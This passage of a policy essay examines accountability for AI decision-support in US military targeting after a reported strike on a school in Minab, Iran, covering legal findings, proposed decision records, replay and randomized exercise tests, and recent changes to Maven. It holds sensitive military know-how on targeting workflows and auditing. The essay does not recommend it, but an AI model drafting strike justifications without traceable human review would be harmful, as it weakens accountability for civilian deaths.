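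UN talks in Geneva are also limited to autonomous weapons. The group of government experts that meets there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a mandate that runs to a review conference in November 2026. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 and a US-led political declaration of 2023 address military AI more broadly, but neither is legally binding. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty, but given relations between the major powers, they suggest national military manuals as a second-best option.

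### Legal findings on Minab

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the failure to update the databases and confirm the building's status was "more than mere negligence", because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

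"Indiscriminate" is a surprising word for a precise strike on one building. The mission seems to reason that the forces were not directing the attack at a military objective because they had not established what the building was. Defenders of the strike could reply that the forces were aiming at what they mistakenly believed was a military objective. The finding therefore depends heavily on whether the forces were reckless.

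Most of the independent assessments find that the United States probably violated the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch said the strike could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake", and Amnesty International called the apparent failure a serious breach. More than 100 US-based experts said on 2 April that the strike likely violated the law and could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged. In March, Just Security thought an out-of-date entry fell well short of the intent needed for a prosecution under the Rome Statute. But Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the failure was so apparent that it would be difficult to deny at least a conscious acceptance of the risk.

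Bo infers awareness partly from how obvious the school was in recent images. But officers who never looked at those images may not have known what they showed, which is closer to negligence. The alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed are better evidence of awareness. But suppose 1 per cent of entries with alerts were wrong and a commander approved 300 such entries. He should have expected about three errors on the list, but only a 1 per cent chance of error at any one site. The case for recklessness is much stronger if a court considers the whole list than if it considers each site separately.

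The mission is not a court, and its findings are not binding. The White House and State Department dismissed the report, largely by attacking the Human Rights Council, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could prosecute only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, which the United States could veto.

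Boothby adds that Iran appears to have clearly breached its own duty to protect civilians by placing a school so close to a military compound. That would not release the United States from its duties. He also lists 18 key questions for the American inquiry, none of them about decision-support software. They include which sources the planners did not consider and whether any doubts reached the people who decided.

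Bo says that if AI was involved, feeding the platform outdated data and failing to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions, because such platforms let planners choose their datasets and flag how recent the data is. If she is right about those functions, investigators would need the platform's settings from late February to establish that violation, but they would not need to know where it ranked the school.

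## How influence could be recorded and tested

Investigators can examine Maven's settings from late February only if somebody saved them. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* and Central Command's answers about the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi both raise the possibility that the US military does not record its use of AI in individual strikes. Better records would be fairly easy to keep, but they would not establish what an officer would have done without a component's output. Investigators would need tests to narrow that down.

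### A usable record of one decision

The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The table shows an example of a fuller record, with invented entries, for the warehouse in the colonel's case.

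| What to record | Entry for the warehouse | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Source items, with dates | One satellite image, two days old; lorry counts for the past fortnight | Whether the evidence was old or counted twice |
| Software versions and settings | Detector 4.2; ranking model 7; weight on night-time traffic | Which software to run again |
| Scores and thresholds | Detector 0.71, threshold 0.50; ranked 2nd of 40 | How close the warehouse came to being left out |
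| What the screen showed, and for how long | No confidence score; file open for 4 minutes | What the colonel could have known |
| Options not displayed | The 30 buildings ranked 11th to 40th | What the ranking kept from the staff |
| Judgement before and after advice | 40% likely to be a weapons store, then 75% | How far she moved |
| Changes, with names and times | Analyst removed four buildings; lawyer objected to one | Who else affected the list |

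A model's version number is useless if the supplier has deleted that version, so contracts would have to require suppliers to keep old models. Display times can overstate how long an officer spent reading, because a file can stay open while the officer is on the telephone.

The record should mark any text that software wrote, because a drafted justification may have played no part in the decision. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Claude automatically drafted legal justifications for strikes.

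The records would need little storage space. At 10 megabytes each, records for all 13,000 targets struck in the Iran campaign would take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The original images and old models would need far more space, but many records could share one copy of each.

Investigators cannot use a strike's outcome to make up for a missing record. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. He also cites Peters and colleagues, who proposed eight criteria for judging a decision, such as timeliness and relevance, but warned that these criteria are of little use without the context and reasons behind the decision.

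Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want Pentagon policy to require logs and a named person accountable for each engagement. The name records authority, not influence.

### Tests that leave the officer out

The weakest of five useful tests is to replay a past case with one component changed. Engineers load the saved inputs and software, and first run the chain unchanged to check that it reproduces the original output. They then change one component and rerun everything after it. If halving the weight on night-time traffic drops the warehouse from second to fourteenth in the ranking, they have established that the original weight put it on the screen.

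Replay can show how the software would have ranked the targets, but not what the colonel would have decided. This hardly matters if the warehouse drops off the screen in the altered ranking, because she would probably never have considered it. But if it only falls from second to fifth, someone has to guess whether she would still have approved it. Her own answer is unreliable because she now knows how the strike turned out. Another officer could judge the altered file, but that would be evidence about officers in general rather than about her.

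A single rerun can also mislead. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same commission that small changes in the input to statistical AI can substantially change its output. Engineers should therefore repeat the replay with many slight variations. They may need to run a language model a hundred times even on identical input, since its wording can change each time. This testing mainly requires engineers' time and work to keep the old software usable.

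Engineers can test a new component on many current cases, instead of one past case, by running it alongside the old one without showing staff its output. A new ranking model, for example, receives the same live data as the old one, and the system logs its list. After a month, engineers know how often the two models' lists differ and for which kinds of site. If the Pentagon had run Claude's replacements this way, it could have counted how often each model left out a report that contradicted the rest of the file.

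The comparison does not show which list is better, because nobody examines the sites that only the new model selects. Scoring the lists against past approvals would favour the old model, because officers could approve only sites on its list. The comparison also does not show how officers would respond to the new list. It takes little staff time, but the force has to pay for the extra computing and give a second supplier access to secret data.

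### Tests that include the officer

A targeting system can prompt an officer to record her own judgement before it shows her the software's. Comparing her first and final answers gives a switch rate or a weight of advice for real decisions. The comparison also distinguishes an officer who already agreed with the software from one who deferred to it.

However, she might have changed her mind on a second look even without advice, and committing to an answer may make her less willing to change it. Software earlier in the chain has also chosen which files she sees, so it influences even her first judgement. If each first judgement took two minutes, recording one for each of 340 targets a day would take over 11 hours of staff time. Recording them for a random tenth of the targets would take just over an hour. The force could then compare final decisions on those files with decisions on the rest,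 to see whether asking for a first judgement changes the outcome.

Organisers can test the whole staff by planting known errors in exercises. They might label a crane lorry as a launcher, leave a school listed as a barracks in the database, or delete a patrol's report from a summary. They then count how many errors remain at approval and note who caught the others. They can also test for errors of omission by suppressing the alert for a real launcher.

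Planting errors in an exercise gives an error rate for a linked system, which the experiments with one person and one adviser could not. But it covers only mistakes the organisers thought of, and people may be more suspicious in an exercise than in a war. It also does not show whether the software caused the mistakes, since a staff with paper maps might accept the same false barracks. Realistic errors take time to construct, and the organisers must remove every one afterwards, because a planted entry that reached a real database could get someone killed.

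The strongest test is to run an exercise in which a computer randomly chooses, for each file, whether to show the staff the system's advice, such as a ranking or summary. Apart from the advice, the files with it and the files without it differ only by chance. A difference in approvals larger than chance would produce is therefore good evidence of the advice's average effect, and finding it doesn't require guessing what the officers were thinking.

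The organisers still have to choose what replaces the missing advice. If they remove a ranking, the files must appear in some other order, and comparing the ranking with a random order measures something different from comparing it with an order chosen by experienced staff. They also need to withhold overlapping components together. In the depot case, withholding either flag alone would have changed nothing, so an exercise would need four groups: one shown both flags, two shown one flag each, and one shown neither.

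Even a perfect trial would measure only the average effect of the advice, so it could not show whether the advice was decisive in a particular approval. It would also take up training time, and the staff would spend some of that time without the tools they would have in war. A commander could hardly run such a trial on real strikes, because the withheld output might be a warning that a building is a school.

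### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a force wants to know whether language-model summaries make its staff accept more planted errors. It expects them to accept 20 per cent without summaries and wants to be able to detect a rise to 25 per cent. The number of planted errors needed in each group is about:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 0.20 and 0.25. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real (the power). The test therefore needs 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 1,090, planted errors per group.

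The exercise needs many more files than that, because staff would soon notice if half of what they saw was false. If one file in ten contains a planted error, the two groups together need 21,800 files. At ten minutes per file, a cell of 20 people would take about 23 eight-hour days to get through them. That is too long for one exercise but feasible over a year of regular ones, provided the software doesn't change much during that time.

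Officers also differ in how careful they are, so 50 files judged by one officer provide less information than 50 files judged by 50 officers. If each officer judges 50 planted errors, all with summaries or all without, and the correlation between one officer's answers is 0.05, the requirement rises to about 3,800 per group. Giving every officer some files with summaries and some without avoids most of this increase.

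Large effects can be detected with much smaller samples. Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent takes only about 80 planted errors per group. A small exercise could therefore reveal that a component is badly misleading the staff, but finding no difference would be weak evidence that the component is harmless.

### What has changed since Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also now uses more open-source intelligence in targeting and has tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets.

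These changes address the failures at Minab fairly directly, since public sources showed a school where the database listed a military site. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so unless a person fixes an entry that Maven flags, the next staff to use that database will start with the same error.

A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the new review had already caught some anomalies. Nobody can judge how well the review works without also knowing how many wrong entries it missed. The Pentagon could test this by planting a hundred outdated entries in an exercise database and counting how many the review flags.

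The reported changes are meant to catch bad targets, not to record how Maven influences decisions. Other parts of the Pentagon have lost some of their ability to keep such records. An inspector general's review released in May found that funding had ended for a platform that managed civilian-harm data and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI-related problems across the Pentagon (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain in protecting civilians. An incident programme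 could help, but only if staff can tell whether AI was involved, and Central Command could not tell in the case of al-Rawi's death.

### Whether another AI check helps

Maven's new review adds another component to the chain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may cross-check less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". They also warn of weaker critical thinking, automation bias, unrepresentative data, and pressure from leaders to cut the time and people allowed for difficult judgements. They add that tools to detect most AI failures automatically do not yet exist, so a checking program may itself fail without warning. They call for continuous testing and retraining of both the algorithms and the people.

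Suppose analysts catch 80 of every 100 wrong entries, and a new check independently catches 60 per cent of whatever they miss. Together they let eight through. If the analysts relax and catch only 50, 20 get through, as many as before the check was added. If the analysts relax any further, more errors get through than before. The check also helps less if it relies on the same outdated sources as the analysts.

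Adding a second check makes influence harder to trace by default. If both the analyst and the software would have stopped a strike, neither passes the but-for test. If neither flags a problem, an investigator has to find out whether the analyst checked properly or assumed that the software had. At Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag old data, although nobody had agreed that it would. Now that Maven flags some old data, staff may more easily forget that it will miss the rest.

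A check can make tracing easier if it leaves a good record. The record has to include the times the check found nothing, because an officer may treat the absence of a flag as confirmation. An entry such as "checked at 14:05 against two images, the newer from 2018; no inconsistency found" would show a reader how old the images were. The force should also run some exercises with the check turned off to see whether analysts catch more on their own.

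### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff, who directs the War College's strategic research department, proposes 13 measures of how well people and software together fit the situation they face. They fall into three groups:

- Representational fit is about the picture the system presents. It includes how accurate the picture is, how well it conveys uncertainty and whether people can understand it.
- Inference fit is about explanations, such as why vehicles have spread out. People score how well competing explanations account for the evidence and whether they agree with what else is known.
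- Output and adaptability fit covers the quality of the decisions and how well the system learns from feedback.

Staffs would rescore every measure in each cycle and watch the trends. Pfaff thinks past accuracy is an adequate basis for trusting a detector, because people can check its labels. His measures are mainly for forecasts and plans, which nobody can check in advance and which ordinary testing doesn't adequately cover. A measure of how well a screen conveys uncertainty would have been useful for Maven's yellow outlines.

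Some of the measures need work. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The launcher detector described earlier would score 0.67 at its strict threshold, 0.31 at the middle one and 0.09 at the loose one. The score is therefore highest at the setting that misses 20 of the 50 launchers, regardless of how dangerous a missed launcher is.

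Pfaff also adopts "cognitive resonance", Putnoki and Orosz's term for how closely recommendations match a decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A model that recommended whatever commanders already favored would score very well. Pfaff wants soldiers to question the software's output, so a force using this measure would also need to count how often soldiers questioned the output and were right.

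None of the 13 measures isolates one component's influence. If a staff's scores rise for six cycles, the software may have improved, the staff may have learned, or the enemy may have become more predictable. Comparing exercise teams' scores with and without a component would help separate these explanations.

### Secrecy, workload and legal exposure

A full decision record would be very sensitive because an adversary who stole it could learn which sources a force relies on and how to keep its own launchers below a detector's threshold. That is a strong reason to classify the record and restrict access to it, but it does not justify keeping no record. Inspectors and congressional committees already handle secret material, and the Pentagon could publish totals, such as how many planted errors its staffs accepted. Officials can also use secrecy as an excuse. The Straits Times reports that officials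 intend to hold back the Minab report until after an election, a delay with no obvious connection to protecting sources. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, told the newspaper that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

The workload objection is weaker, because software can fill in most of the record automatically. Only the officer's judgements and reasons take her time, and the force can ask for those on a sample of files and never when troops are under fire. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that people carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage, which would take more time. At ten minutes a review and four stages, the 340 targets struck on an average day in Iran would occupy about 28 people on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters can spare that many, although reviewing the candidates that were never struck would take many more.

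The hardest objection to answer is that these records could expose officers to legal action. A record that an officer saw a score of 0.55 and approved the strike anyway could help convict her. She may respond by always entering "uncertain" as her first judgement, which would make that entry worthless. Pfaff describes a related problem for commanders. Holding them responsible for what they should have known may discourage them from using systems they cannot fully understand, but a looser standard could let them use the software's opacity to excuse human failure.

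Records can also protect people, such as an officer accused of ignoring a warning that never appeared on her screen. Forces could bar disciplinary use of answers given in exercises, much as military aviation keeps some safety investigations separate from legal ones. They could not reasonably offer the same protection for records of real strikes, which courts may need, so officers would probably still record some answers defensively. Scores, versions and display times would be less affected, because the software records them automatically.
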